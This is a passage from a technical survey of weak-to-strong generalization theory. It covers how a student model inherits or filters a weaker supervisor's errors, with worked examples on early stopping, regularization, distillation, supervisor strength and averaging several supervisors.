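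- With d⁵ neurons, the supervisor can learn both parts. But if the degree-4 part is tiny, about d^(−5), the student must choose between missing it and training long enough to copy the supervisor's degree-4 mistakes. The supervisor's error is about d^(−3), and the student's best is about d^(−5) instead of d^(−6).

In the first example, the supervisor's labels contain almost nothing of the degree-4 part, so the student can learn almost none of it, however long it trains. In the second, the labels contain the degree-4 part mixed with mistakes that the student learns at the same speed.

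### Leading directions and the tail

Early stopping can also filter the noise that a supervisor picks up from its own training labels. In the bound by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, the student uses each pseudolabel once, in a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, and first learns the directions in which its features vary most. It copies the supervisor's noise in full in the directions it has learned and damps it in the rest, the tail. With more pseudolabels or larger training steps, the student learns more directions.

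The best stopping point balances these two contributions. Suppose the variance of the features in direction k falls as 1/k², for both models, and the target lies entirely in the first direction. If the supervisor trained on N noisy true labels and the student has learned K directions, the student's error is of order

K/N + 1/(K⁴√N)

Constants and logarithmic factors are missing here. The first term is inherited error, which grows with every direction the student learns. The second is what remains of the error in the tail. With N = 10,000, the supervisor's own error is about 0.01, and the student's depends on K as follows:

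| Directions learned, K | Inherited error | Damped error from the tail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | about 0 | 0.0100 |

In simulations with 100-dimensional inputs, the student's error was also lowest partway through training. Stopping early helped most when the target lay in few directions.

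Training on more pseudolabels does not have to increase the error that the student inherits. A developer can reduce the step size as the number of pseudolabels grows, which keeps K fixed and lets the student average out the errors of its own training. But no choice of step size or stopping time removes supervisor noise in the directions that the target occupies, because the student has to learn those directions.

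### Making up for a missing penalty

A ridge penalty on large weights also limits the student. It can help even when direction does not distinguish the supervisor's error from the signal. In one of Moniri and Hassani's models, for example, all features have the same variance and the target is equally likely to lie in any direction. The gain in that model comes from correcting the overall size of the supervisor's weights.

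Take 100 features, true weights with a total squared size of 1, and a supervisor that fits 300 true labels by least squares without a penalty. If the label noise has variance 1, the noise in the supervisor's weights gives it an error of about 0.5. A student with unlimited pseudolabels and a penalty of λ ends up with the supervisor's weights divided by 1 + λ. This shrinks the noise but also the signal, so its error is

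(λ/(1 + λ))² + 0.5/(1 + λ)²

With λ = 0.5, the error is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33, and any penalty between 0 and 2 gives some gain. The supervisor could have reached a slightly lower error on its own, about 0.30, with its best penalty, which is the noise variance times the number of features per label (1/3 here).

Moniri and Hassani prove that if the supervisor's penalty is at or above its best value, no ridge penalty on the student produces a gain in this model. If the supervisor's penalty is below that value and the student has more pseudolabels than features, any sufficiently small student penalty produces a gain. A student with fewer pseudolabels than features loses part of the signal for lack of data. It can gain only if the supervisor's penalty is far enough below the best value and the student's penalty falls within a range that excludes zero.

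This limit filters out noise that has inflated the supervisor's weights. But if the supervisor has already shrunk its weights too far, another penalty moves the weights even further from their true values.

### Regularization and the rate of improvement

Scaling laws describe how fast error falls as the number n of true labels grows, so they determine whether such a correction matters with large amounts of data. If error is proportional to n^(−0.5), for example, 100 times as many labels reduce it by a factor of 10. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study when the student's exponent can be better than its supervisor's. Both models are random-feature networks with a ridge penalty, and the supervisor trains on noisy labels.

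Suppose the target's squared size in direction k is 1/k³. A model that learns K directions from n true labels misses about 1/K² of the target and picks up noise of about K/n. The total error is smallest when K is about n^(1/3), where it is about n^(−2/3). With a million labels, that means 100 directions and an error of about 0.0001. A wide supervisor with too small a penalty may learn about as many directions as it has labels. Its noise is then about n/n = 1, and more data does not reduce it. A student with enough pseudolabels and the right penalty can still learn just the first n^(1/3) directions from this supervisor and achieve the n^(−2/3) rate.

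The general results depend on what dominates the supervisor's error:

- If the supervisor has the best possible width and penalty, no student improves the exponent.
- If noise dominates, some choice of width, penalty and number of pseudolabels always improves it.
- If the supervisor's error comes mainly from its limited width or too strong a penalty, the student can improve the exponent only under narrower conditions. The student must be wider than the supervisor and the target must be concentrated enough in the leading directions. This can happen even when the supervisor's training labels are free of noise.

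The first result is compatible with that of Medvedev and colleagues, whose student outperforms an optimally trained supervisor. Their supervisor has the best weights for a fixed, narrow width, whereas Wu, Chen and colleagues also choose the best width. A developer who can widen the supervisor and tune its penalty may not need the student, at least for improving the exponent.

With unlimited pseudolabels, the student's penalty no longer affects the exponent, so only the student's width can limit what it learns. The student then improves the exponent only if it has fewer features than its supervisor, whereas in weak-to-strong generalization the student is usually the larger model.

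### Too few or too many pseudolabels

A student can also improve on its supervisor without a penalty or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first study a supervisor and a student that use the same p features. Each finds the smallest weights that fit all its labels exactly. The supervisor trains on n noisy true labels, and the student trains on m pseudolabels from the supervisor.

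If m is at least p, the pseudolabels determine every weight, and the student reproduces the supervisor exactly. If m is smaller, the student keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the span of its m inputs. On average, it keeps more in high-variance feature directions than in low-variance ones. If all features had the same variance, the student would lose signal and error in equal proportion, and there would be no gain. With unequal variances, it can lose a larger share of the supervisor's error than of the signal.

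The thresholds depend on how fast the variances decline. Let the variance of feature i be i^(−a), and let p and n grow in proportion. When m is a fixed fraction of p:

- for a between 1 and 2, every fraction below 1 produces a gain
- for a between 2 and about 2.41, only fractions above a critical value do

The results are less favourable when m stays fixed while p grows. For a below 2 and low label noise, a student trained on a single pseudolabel is worse than its supervisor, and it improves on the supervisor only above a minimum number of pseudolabels. That minimum rises as the noise falls, because a more accurate supervisor has less error to filter out while the student still loses signal. At a = 1.8, halving a small noise variance multiplies the minimum by about 2.4. For a between 2 and 2.5 and sufficiently low noise, no fixed number of pseudolabels is enough for the student to improve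 on its supervisor.

Simulations with 400 features and 200 true labels came close to the predictions:

| Decline of variances, a | Noise variance | Predicted numbers of pseudolabels with a gain | In simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16 to 399 | 18 to 399 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 to 399 | 1 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34 to 399 | 39 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 to 3 and 29 to 399 | 1 to 2 and 30 to 399 |

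The upper end of the range is always the same here, because a student with 400 pseudolabels is a copy of its supervisor. The gain shrinks gradually as the number of pseudolabels approaches 400.

### Two possible bottlenecks

Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the two models separate random features, so that the student can be wider than the supervisor. The target depends on only some of the p input coordinates, and the errors in the supervisor's labels come only from its limited width, not from random noise. In this setting, either the number of pseudolabels or the student's width can be the bottleneck.

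Write every quantity as a fraction of p: v for the coordinates that carry signal, t for the supervisor's width, w for the student's width and m for the number of pseudolabels. Let Λ be v − t if the supervisor has fewer features than there are signal coordinates, and (1 − v)(t − v)/(1 − t) if it has more. A gain requires both m and w to exceed v. If pseudolabels are scarcer than student features (m < w) and m is below 1, there is a gain only when m lies between

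(w + 3v − Λ ± √((w + 3v − Λ)² − 16vw))/4

If there is no such range, because the number under the square root is zero or negative, no m in this regime works. If student features are scarcer (w < m) and w is below 1, the student gains when w − v > Λ and

m > 2w(w − v)/(w − v − Λ)

This second condition has no upper limit. When 20 of 400 coordinates carry signal, the supervisor has 16 features and the student has 320, the formulas predict a gain for about 45 to 143 pseudolabels and again above about 649. Between those two ranges, the student does worse than its supervisor. Its error is especially large around 320 pseudolabels, where it has just enough weights to fit them all and small irregularities in the sample can change those weights drastically.

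They call the general rule the active-bottleneck principle. Whichever is scarcer, the student's width or its supply of pseudolabels, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out, and adding more of the other only makes the student's estimates less noisy. If both exceed the number of input coordinates, the student filters out nothing and copies the supervisor. So the advice to limit pseudolabels holds only when they are the bottleneck. If width is the bottleneck, collecting more pseudolabels eventually helps.

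Either bottleneck filters out errors in the many coordinates where the inputs vary little, but mostly keeps errors in the few high-variance coordinates that carry the signal. A bottleneck narrower than the signal also removes part of the true signal.

### Evidence from language-model distillation

The largest relevant experiments come from distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's predicted probabilities. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens (pieces of words). The supervisors, or teachers, could be smaller or larger than their students. The students trained only on the teachers' probabilities, and some predicted real text better than their teachers did.

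Zeinalpour and Najafi report that the gain in these experiments shrinks towards zero once a student has trained on enough teacher-labelled text, even if the student has much greater capacity than its teacher. They regard this as the first evidence from large language models for the upper half of their range. The evidence fits their theory, but a theory of early stopping predicts the same decline, because more text also means more training steps.

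Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training on real text. With enough data or computing power, distillation never produced the better model. It was more efficient only below a certain amount of training, which depended on the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses.

In their experiments, the teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's overall loss, which seems to conflict with the theories of error structure. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large teacher trained briefly produced equally good students if their losses were equal. But all the teachers had similar architectures and learned from the same collection of English web text, so those with equal losses probably made similar mistakes. Testing these theories would require comparing teachers with equal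 losses but deliberately different errors, which the experiments did not do.

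## What the bounds predict for a stronger supervisor

A better supervisor usually means one with a lower error, which it can reach by training on more true labels, having richer pretrained features, or having features more like the student's. These changes affect the student differently, and some can make the student less accurate even as they lower the supervisor's error.

The bounds are easier to compare when the student's error is divided by the supervisor's. For a least-squares student that can represent the target, this ratio is the share of the supervisor's error that the student copies.

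### Lower total error

Supervisors A and B in the misfit examples had the same error but produced different students. Suppose a supervisor D errs by 1.5u, where u is still a function the student can represent. D's error is 2.25, less than half of A's 5. But D's student copies all of D's mistake, so its error is also 2.25, while A's student has an error of 1.

The same thing can happen when a developer improves one supervisor. By Li and Cai's formulas, the student's error falls only by the amount of inherited error that the improvement removes. Removing filtered error just reduces the gain. Starting from A, the formulas give:

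| Supervisor's mistake | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + 2v (supervisor A) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| u + v | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5u + 2v | 4.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.5u + v | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Halving the v part cuts the supervisor's error from 5 to 2 but leaves the student's error unchanged. Halving the u part reduces the supervisor's error only slightly but cuts the student's error by three quarters. The two errors fall in proportion only if both parts shrink by the same factor.

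Li and Cai prove a general version of these calculations. Let e be the supervisor's error and ε the lowest error that the student's class allows. The student's error can then be anything from ε to ε + e, and the gain anything from −ε to e − ε. Every value in these ranges occurs for some supervisor with error e. If ε is positive and smaller than e, the two numbers do not determine whether the student beats its supervisor. A lower supervisor error guarantees only that the student's largest possible error, ε + e, is lower.

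The same outcome can occur for classifiers in Lang and colleagues' theory of similar examples. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of a class. Half of these mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours, and the other half form a cluster with no neighbours outside it. A student that treats neighbours alike can correct the first half, leaving it with an error of 10%. If more training lets the supervisor correct the first half itself, its error also falls to 10%. Its remaining mistakes are all in the isolated cluster, so the expansion c is 0 and the student's error is still 10%.

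### More true labels for the supervisor

In Dong and colleagues' exact formulas, the errors that the supervisor and student get from label noise both contain the factor 1/(n − d_w − 1), where n is the number of true labels the supervisor trained on. Dividing one error by the other removes n:

student's noise error / supervisor's noise error = (d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)) / d_w

In the earlier example, the supervisor had 100 feature directions, the student had 20, they shared 10, and the student trained on 2,000 pseudolabels. The student's error is 10.9% of the supervisor's, however many true labels the supervisor has. Going from 1,000 true labels to 10,000 divides both errors by 11, so the student copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes but the same share of them.

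More labels do not help with what the supervisor's features leave out. If that is again a part of the target with a squared size of 0.05, and the label noise has variance 1, the formulas give:

| True labels | Supervisor error | Student error, at most | Student error / supervisor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.068 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 85% |

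The student keeps improving, but almost all its remaining error comes from the missing features. Dong and colleagues prove a related lower bound on PGR. When the features are slightly imperfect, the bound is highest at the smallest number of true labels the theorem covers and falls as that number grows. In their simulations, PGR could also fall as the supervisor's training data grew. PGR can therefore fall even as the student keeps improving.

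Their bound on the student's performance relative to direct training on the same true labels first rises, then falls as n grows.

### Richer features

Better pretraining can give the supervisor features that capture more of the target. Xue and colleagues note that this shrinks P_s(I − P_w), the part of their formula that represents what the student can express but the supervisor cannot.

Their worked example has a supervisor with one noisy feature of signal strength a. They prove that, in the limit, the supervisor's error is 1 − a and the student's is (1 − a)². Subtracting the two gives a gain of a(1 − a), which is largest when a is one half:

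| Signal strength, a | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Here the student copies a share 1 − a of the supervisor's error, and this share falls as the supervisor gets stronger. The student would be nearly perfect with true labels, so its PGR is a, which rises with the supervisor's strength. The gain, however, shrinks once a passes 1/2, so an experimenter who measured only the gain would wrongly conclude that supervisors become less effective beyond that point. The same is true for random-feature students that reach the quadratic limit.

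Xue and colleagues write only that a more powerful supervisor "potentially" leads to a smaller prediction gap. A counterexample shows why they need the qualification. Let w be another function of unit size that is uncorrelated with u and v and that the student can represent. The target is 5u + 4w, and the supervisor's only feature is 4u + 4w − 2v. With unlimited true labels, the supervisor's best prediction is that feature itself. The supervisor's mistake is then −u − 2v, so its error is 5 and the student's is 1, the same as with supervisor A.

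If the supervisor gains a second feature, −0.6u + w + 0.8v, its best prediction becomes 3.7u + 4.5w − 1.6v and its error falls to 4.5. Its mistake is now −1.3u + 0.5w − 1.6v, and the student copies the u and w parts, for an error of 1.69 + 0.25 = 1.94. The student's error nearly doubles, even though the supervisor kept its old feature and became more accurate. This happens because the new feature lets the supervisor reduce its error along v, which the student would have filtered out anyway, while increasing its error along u and w. The problem would disappear if the supervisor's features could express the whole target.

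Extra features also add noise. In the setting of Dong and colleagues, when the label noise has variance 1, each extra direction that the supervisor shares with the student adds about 1/n to the student's error, where n is the number of true labels. With 1,000 true labels, ten more shared directions add about 0.01, so they help the student only if they capture more than that much of the target.

### Greater likeness to the student

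A supervisor can also become stronger by becoming more like the student, for example when a developer replaces it with a larger model from the student's model family. If the supervisor's features already capture the target, only noise matters, and making the supervisor more like the student can improve the supervisor but harm the student.

In the earlier example, the supervisor's error from noise was about 0.1 and the student's was about 0.0109. Suppose the developer instead gives the supervisor the same 20 features as the student. The supervisor then has fewer weights to fit, so its error falls by a factor of five, to 20/1,000 = 0.02. But the student can now express all of the supervisor's noise, so it copies every mistake and its error nearly doubles, also to 0.02.

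This can reverse when the original supervisor lacks features that the student has. A supervisor with the student's features can express everything the student can. If the original supervisor missed more than about 0.009 of the target, the student does better with the supervisor that shares its features.

### Limits set by error and disagreement

The theorems above depend on linear models. Yao and colleagues' limit on a classifier's gain holds whatever method trained the student. In full, it is

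supervisor error − C√D ≤ student error ≤ supervisor error + C√D

Errors here are average KL divergences from the target, D is the KL divergence between the supervisor's outputs and the student's, and C is an unspecified positive constant. If D stays the same, both bounds fall by the same amount as the supervisor's error. Yao and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a strong supervisor.

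The limits alone do not justify that advice. A student's error can lie anywhere between its limits, so we can rank two students by them only when their ranges do not overlap. The proof also extends to regression, so we can apply it to the supervisors above. D's student matches its labels perfectly, so both its limits are 2.25. A's student has a disagreement of 4, so its limits are 5 − 2C and 5 + 2C. That range is centered on 5 and must include the student's actual error of 1, so it also includes 2.25.

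A second theorem concerns calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% probability to each of many answers, about 70% of them are correct. Yao and colleagues use a calibration error that adds up the average mismatch for each class and ranges from 0 to 2. They prove that the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most

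2√(1 − e^(−D))

A student that imitates its supervisor closely therefore ends up about as well calibrated as its supervisor. The limit is loose, though, because with D = 0.01 the two calibration errors can still differ by up to 0.2. For yes-or-no tasks, that equals a difference of 0.1 in expected calibration error, the more common measure. The smallest supervisors in the paper's experiments had expected calibration errors of only 0.042 and 0.049, so D would have to be far below 0.01 for the theorem to be very informative.

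Those experiments used four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, another family of language models. The task was to predict which of two replies people had judged less harmful. Separate sets of 4,000 examples supplied the true labels, the inputs for pseudolabelling, and the test. For any given student, a larger supervisor produced higher accuracy, but calibration error fell and then rose as the supervisor grew. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off, because larger models tend to be less well calibrated while a smaller supervisor leaves more disagreement. The smallest Pythia model was the least accurate in its family and the best calibrated. Someone who uses the student's confidence to decide which answers to check might therefore prefer a different supervisor from someone who cares only about accuracy.

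Longer training brought students closer to their supervisors on both measures. GPT-2-XL even fell below the 90.95% accuracy of GPT-2-Base, its supervisor.

### What happens when real supervisors grow

Burns and colleagues varied supervisor size over a much wider range, and their results differ by task:

| Task | PGR as the supervisor grows | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | rises | above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
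| Chess puzzles | rises substantially | near 0 for the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models are close in size |
| Reward modelling | stays low | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The experiments varied the amount of pretraining, which mostly changes a supervisor's features. The rising PGR on language tasks and chess fits Xue and colleagues' example, in which richer features reduce the share of error that the student copies, but not a model in which supervisors differ only in how many true labels they have. The reward-modelling results fit neither well, because the student recovered less than half of the performance gap even when the supervisor was close to it in size.

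With the supervisor fixed, larger students had higher PGR on language tasks but lower PGR on chess. Burns and colleagues therefore tried using two intermediate models to reach the largest chess model. The smallest model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for the next, and so on. PGR improved, especially for the largest students. The same procedure gave only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

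The linear theory suggests one reason such a chain might help. Each intermediate student filters out the errors it cannot represent before it labels data for the next student, so the final student is never trained on those errors. But if an intermediate student cannot represent part of the target, it filters out that part too.

Larger gaps between the models also made training less stable. In reward modelling, accuracy usually rose throughout training when the gap was small, but when it was large, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the student had seen all the data once. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels was highest would have raised PGR by about 15 points. A stronger supervisor may therefore help partly by making it less important when training stops.

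Later results on supervisor strength come from related but different procedures. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a method for aligning chatbots improved a 7-billion-parameter model more with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compares 30 teacher models whose written answers train six student models on six tasks, and holds accuracy fixed by considering only correct answers. The strongest teacher was not always the best for a given student, and choosing answers that suited the student worked better than choosing by the teacher's strength. Those teachers supplied whole answers and were not necessarily weaker than their students, so the finding supports the general point about matching supervisors to students but not any particular bound.

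### Similar mistakes and smaller improvements

None of these experiments separates a supervisor's accuracy from its likeness to the student. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to do so with a measure of similarity called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is about 0.28. A score of 0 means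 they agree no more than independent models would. Two models that make different mistakes score lower than two that choose the same wrong option.

Goel and colleagues tested four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiments. Before training the student in each of the 12 pairs, they measured its similarity to the supervisor, which was already fine-tuned on the task. They then compared this similarity with how much training improved the student's accuracy. The correlation was −0.85, so students tended to improve more on tasks where the two models were less similar.

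Much of that correlation probably reflects how good the student was to begin with. A student that starts out bad at a task disagrees with its fine-tuned supervisor and also has a lot of room to improve. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation shrank to −0.35. It remained statistically significant, but similarity then explained only about an eighth of the remaining variation.

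Averaged over all 180 training runs, accuracy was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

The student's gain over its supervisor was 3.3 points, less than half of its 7.4-point improvement over its own starting accuracy. A more similar supervisor could reduce the improvement without reducing the gain, so the correlation is not a direct test of the bounds.

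Goel and colleagues also found that the student trained on pseudolabels was right on 71.9% of the questions where the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on true labels was right. The pseudolabel student was right on 42.2% of the questions where the supervisor was right but the student trained on true labels was wrong. They attribute the second figure to knowledge that the supervisor has and the student lacks. Some of it may be variation between training runs, since retraining the same model usually changes some of its answers. If most of it does come from the supervisor's knowledge, training on true labels does not set an upper limit on what a student can learn from a supervisor that knows different things.

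Such supervisors may be getting rarer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure each model's similarity to others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar, even though CAPA adjusts for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. They note that to show that similarity causes smaller gains, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

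Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend by measuring more simply how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with a third by chance. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate pairs agreed on more of their errors, even after the team accounted for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures and similar sizes.

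### Fewer mistakes, but more of them shared

More similar mistakes do not necessarily mean more mistakes in common, because more accurate models make fewer mistakes overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity to separate the two effects. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

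p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In an experiment with 15 open-weight models, pairs of models judged the same claims. Reading each model's judgment from its internal activations instead of its text output cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. All of the improvement came from lower error rates, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

We can apply the same identity to the results of *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested language models as judges of which of two replies is better. On one benchmark, six frontier models were right 89% of the time on average, and five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time. Errors had a correlation of 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one, but 0.42 between frontier models from different companies. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed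 the correlation among frontier models.

Suppose a frontier model is the student, and a developer replaces its open-weight supervisor with a frontier model from another company. Putting the averages into the identity gives:

| | Open-weight supervisor | Frontier supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate | 34% | 11% |
| Both models wrong | about 5% | about 5% |
| Supervisor wrong, student initially right | about 29% | about 6% |
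| Share of supervisor's mistakes that the student already makes | about 14% | about 48% |

The stronger supervisor gives far fewer wrong labels on questions the student already answers correctly, so the student has far fewer new mistakes to learn. But it is no better at correcting the student's own mistakes, since the two models are still wrong together about as often, and on those questions the labels confirm the student's error. These figures are averages over one benchmark, measured before either model was trained on the other's labels, so they predict which mistakes a student is exposed to but not which it will copy.

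Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did, even though the larger ones had more capacity to fit those mistakes. If the difference between the two models protects the student from copying mistakes, the student should copy a larger share of them when the supervisor is closer to it in strength.

A stronger supervisor therefore usually helps by making fewer mistakes rather than mistakes the student is less likely to copy. The student does copy a smaller share of the mistakes in Xue and colleagues' example, where richer features remove systematic error. That share stays the same when more true labels remove only noise, and it rises to 100% when the supervisor has the same features as the student.

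## What the bounds predict for several supervisors combined

A developer with several supervisors can average their outputs or take a majority vote, then train one student on the result. If the supervisors make different mistakes, those mistakes partly cancel, so the combined labels are usually more accurate than a typical supervisor's. The student benefits only if it would otherwise have copied the mistakes that cancel.

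### Two averages with the same error

In the misfit examples, the student can represent u but not v. Supervisor A errs by u + 2v and has an error of 5. If a second supervisor errs by u − 2v, it also has an error of 5, but the average of the two errs by u and has an error of only 1. A student trained on this average has an error of 1, the same as a student trained on A alone, because the student trained on A doesn't copy the v part of A's error.

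Supervisor B errs by 2u + v. If a second supervisor errs by −2u + v, the average of the two errs by v, and its error is again 1. This time the mistakes the student would copy cancel, so the student's error falls from 4 to 0.

| | u + 2v and u − 2v | 2u + v and −2u + v |
|---|---|---|
| Error of each supervisor | 5 | 5 |
| Error of their average | 1 | 1 |
| Student's error with one supervisor | 1 | 4 |
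| Student's error with the average | 1 | 0 |

The two pairs match on every measure of the supervisors' own errors, including the correlation between the two supervisors' errors, which is −0.6 in both pairs. A developer therefore couldn't determine from these measures, even if they were exact, which pair would help the student.

### How shared error limits averaging

Suppose m supervisors have equal amounts of inherited error, and the inherited parts of any two have correlation r. Correlation here means the average product of the two parts divided by their common squared size, so a constant bias in the same direction counts as correlated. Averaging divides each part by m, and squaring the sum gives m² products, each divided by m². Of these, m pair a supervisor with itself and equal the inherited error. The other m(m − 1) pair two different supervisors and equal r times the inherited error.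 Adding them up gives

inherited error of the average = inherited error of one supervisor × (r + (1 − r)/m)

If the target is realizable, this is also the student's error. The factor in brackets is:

| Correlation, r | 2 supervisors | 5 supervisors | 10 supervisors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 52% | 46% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

When r is positive, adding supervisors cannot reduce the average's inherited error below a fraction r of a single supervisor's. If each supervisor's inherited error consists of a component shared by all and a separate component uncorrelated with the others, r is the shared component's fraction of the total. The average keeps all of the shared error and 1/m of the rest. Negative correlations would reduce the error further, as in the pair containing B, but they are hard to get in large groups. For example,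 the pairwise correlations among ten supervisors cannot all be below −1/9.

Averaging several supervisors reduces the error from sampling noise but often not the error from missing features. In the earlier example based on the formula of Dong and colleagues, a supervisor trained on 1,000 true labels produced a student with an error of about 0.06, including 0.05 from a part of the target that the supervisor's features missed. Averaging ten such supervisors, each with the same features and its own 1,000 labels, reduces the noise part from about 0.011 to 0.001 but leaves the 0.05. A single supervisor trained on all 10,000 labels would do about as well. If five of the ten had features for the missing part, the average would understate that part by half, and the error from it would fall to a quarter, 0.0125.

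Averaging equally good supervisors never harms a least-squares student. If the supervisors differ in quality, the student's error is at most the mean of the errors it would have with each supervisor alone, but it can exceed the lowest of them. For example, if the student would inherit no error from one supervisor and an error of 2u from another, it inherits an error of u from their average, so it would have done better with the first supervisor alone.

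### Choosing the weights

A developer does not have to weight supervisors equally. Li and Cai give the exact error of a student trained on any weighted average. Let the weights w₁, …, w_m sum to 1, since otherwise the average would rescale the target as well. Let eⱼ be supervisor j's mistake and aⱼ the part of it that the student can represent. For a student that finds the best fit in a linear space,

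error of the weighted labels = Σ wⱼwₖE[eⱼeₖ]

student error = ε + Σ wⱼwₖE[aⱼaₖ]

Both sums run over all pairs of supervisors, including each supervisor paired with itself, and ε is again the lowest error the student's class allows. The formula holds because training a linear student on a weighted average of the supervisors' labels gives the same weighted average of the students trained on each supervisor separately.

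The first sum uses the products of the supervisors' raw errors, and the second uses only the inherited parts. Li and Cai prove that knowing all the raw products is not enough to determine the student's error. Given enough dimensions inside and outside the student's class, the student's error can range as widely as it can with a single supervisor. The pairs above show both ends of this range, since their raw products are identical but their students' errors are 1 and 0.

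Standard methods for combining forecasts choose weights that minimize the error of the combined forecast. When errors are uncorrelated, these methods weight each supervisor in inverse proportion to its error. These weights can be very bad for the student. Suppose supervisors P and Q have uncorrelated errors. P has an inherited error of 0.01 and a filtered error of 99, and Q has an inherited error of 1 and a filtered error of 0.01.

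| Weights | Weight on P | Error of the labels | Student's inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate labels | 1% | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Equal | 50% | 25.0 | 0.25 |
| Most accurate student | 99% | 97.1 | 0.0099 |

The weights that give the most accurate labels almost ignore P, although the student would have filtered out nearly all of P's mistakes. These weights leave about 99 times as much inherited error as the best weights and do worse than equal weights. Li and Cai use an example of this form to prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

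That ratio leaves out ε. If ε were 10, the student's total error would be 10.98 with the worst of these weights and 10.01 with the best, a small difference. As long as no weight is negative, bad weights also cannot add more error than the largest inherited error of any single supervisor, which is 1 here. The result matters most when the student could otherwise become nearly perfect.

These results assume squared loss and a single linear learner whose settings do not change with the labels. They cover a final layer trained on frozen features, but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. Ridge regression is also linear, but its formula has an extra term because supervisors' mistakes can offset the student's tendency to shrink its outputs. Without that term, the formula can predict a gain when the full formula predicts a loss.

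All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were not. Li and Cai do not establish how often real supervisors resemble the second case. The best weights also depend on the target, because the inherited errors do, so computing them may require information that the supervisors' labels do not contain.

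### When one more supervisor helps

The same formula shows when it is worth adding a supervisor. Let x be the inherited mistake of the best current mixture, using no negative weights, and let h be the inherited mistake of the candidate. Giving the candidate a small weight t changes the mistake to (1 − t)x + th, whose squared size is

E[x²] − 2t(E[x²] − E[xh]) + t² × E[(h − x)²]

For small t the last term is negligible, so the student improves if and only if

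E[xh] < E[x²]

A candidate with no inherited error always passes this test if x is not zero, but a candidate with the same inherited error as the current mixture fails it, no matter how different its other errors are.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, the current supervisor errs by u + v and the candidate by 2v. If the candidate gets weight t, the error of the combined labels is 2 + 2t², which grows with t, so a test based on label accuracy would reject the candidate. But the student's error is (1 − t)², which falls to 0 when the candidate replaces the current supervisor entirely. In another example, the candidate errs by u − v, and equal weights halve the error of the labels, from 2 to 1. The same test would accept this candidate, although the student's error stays at 1 for every choice of weights.

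Negative weights can remove errors that ordinary averaging cannot. If one supervisor errs by u and another by 2u, every ordinary average errs by at least u, but weights of 2 and −1 cancel the error. To choose these weights, the developer has to know that the second supervisor's error is twice the first's. The wrong weights can amplify errors.

### Students that already act like an average

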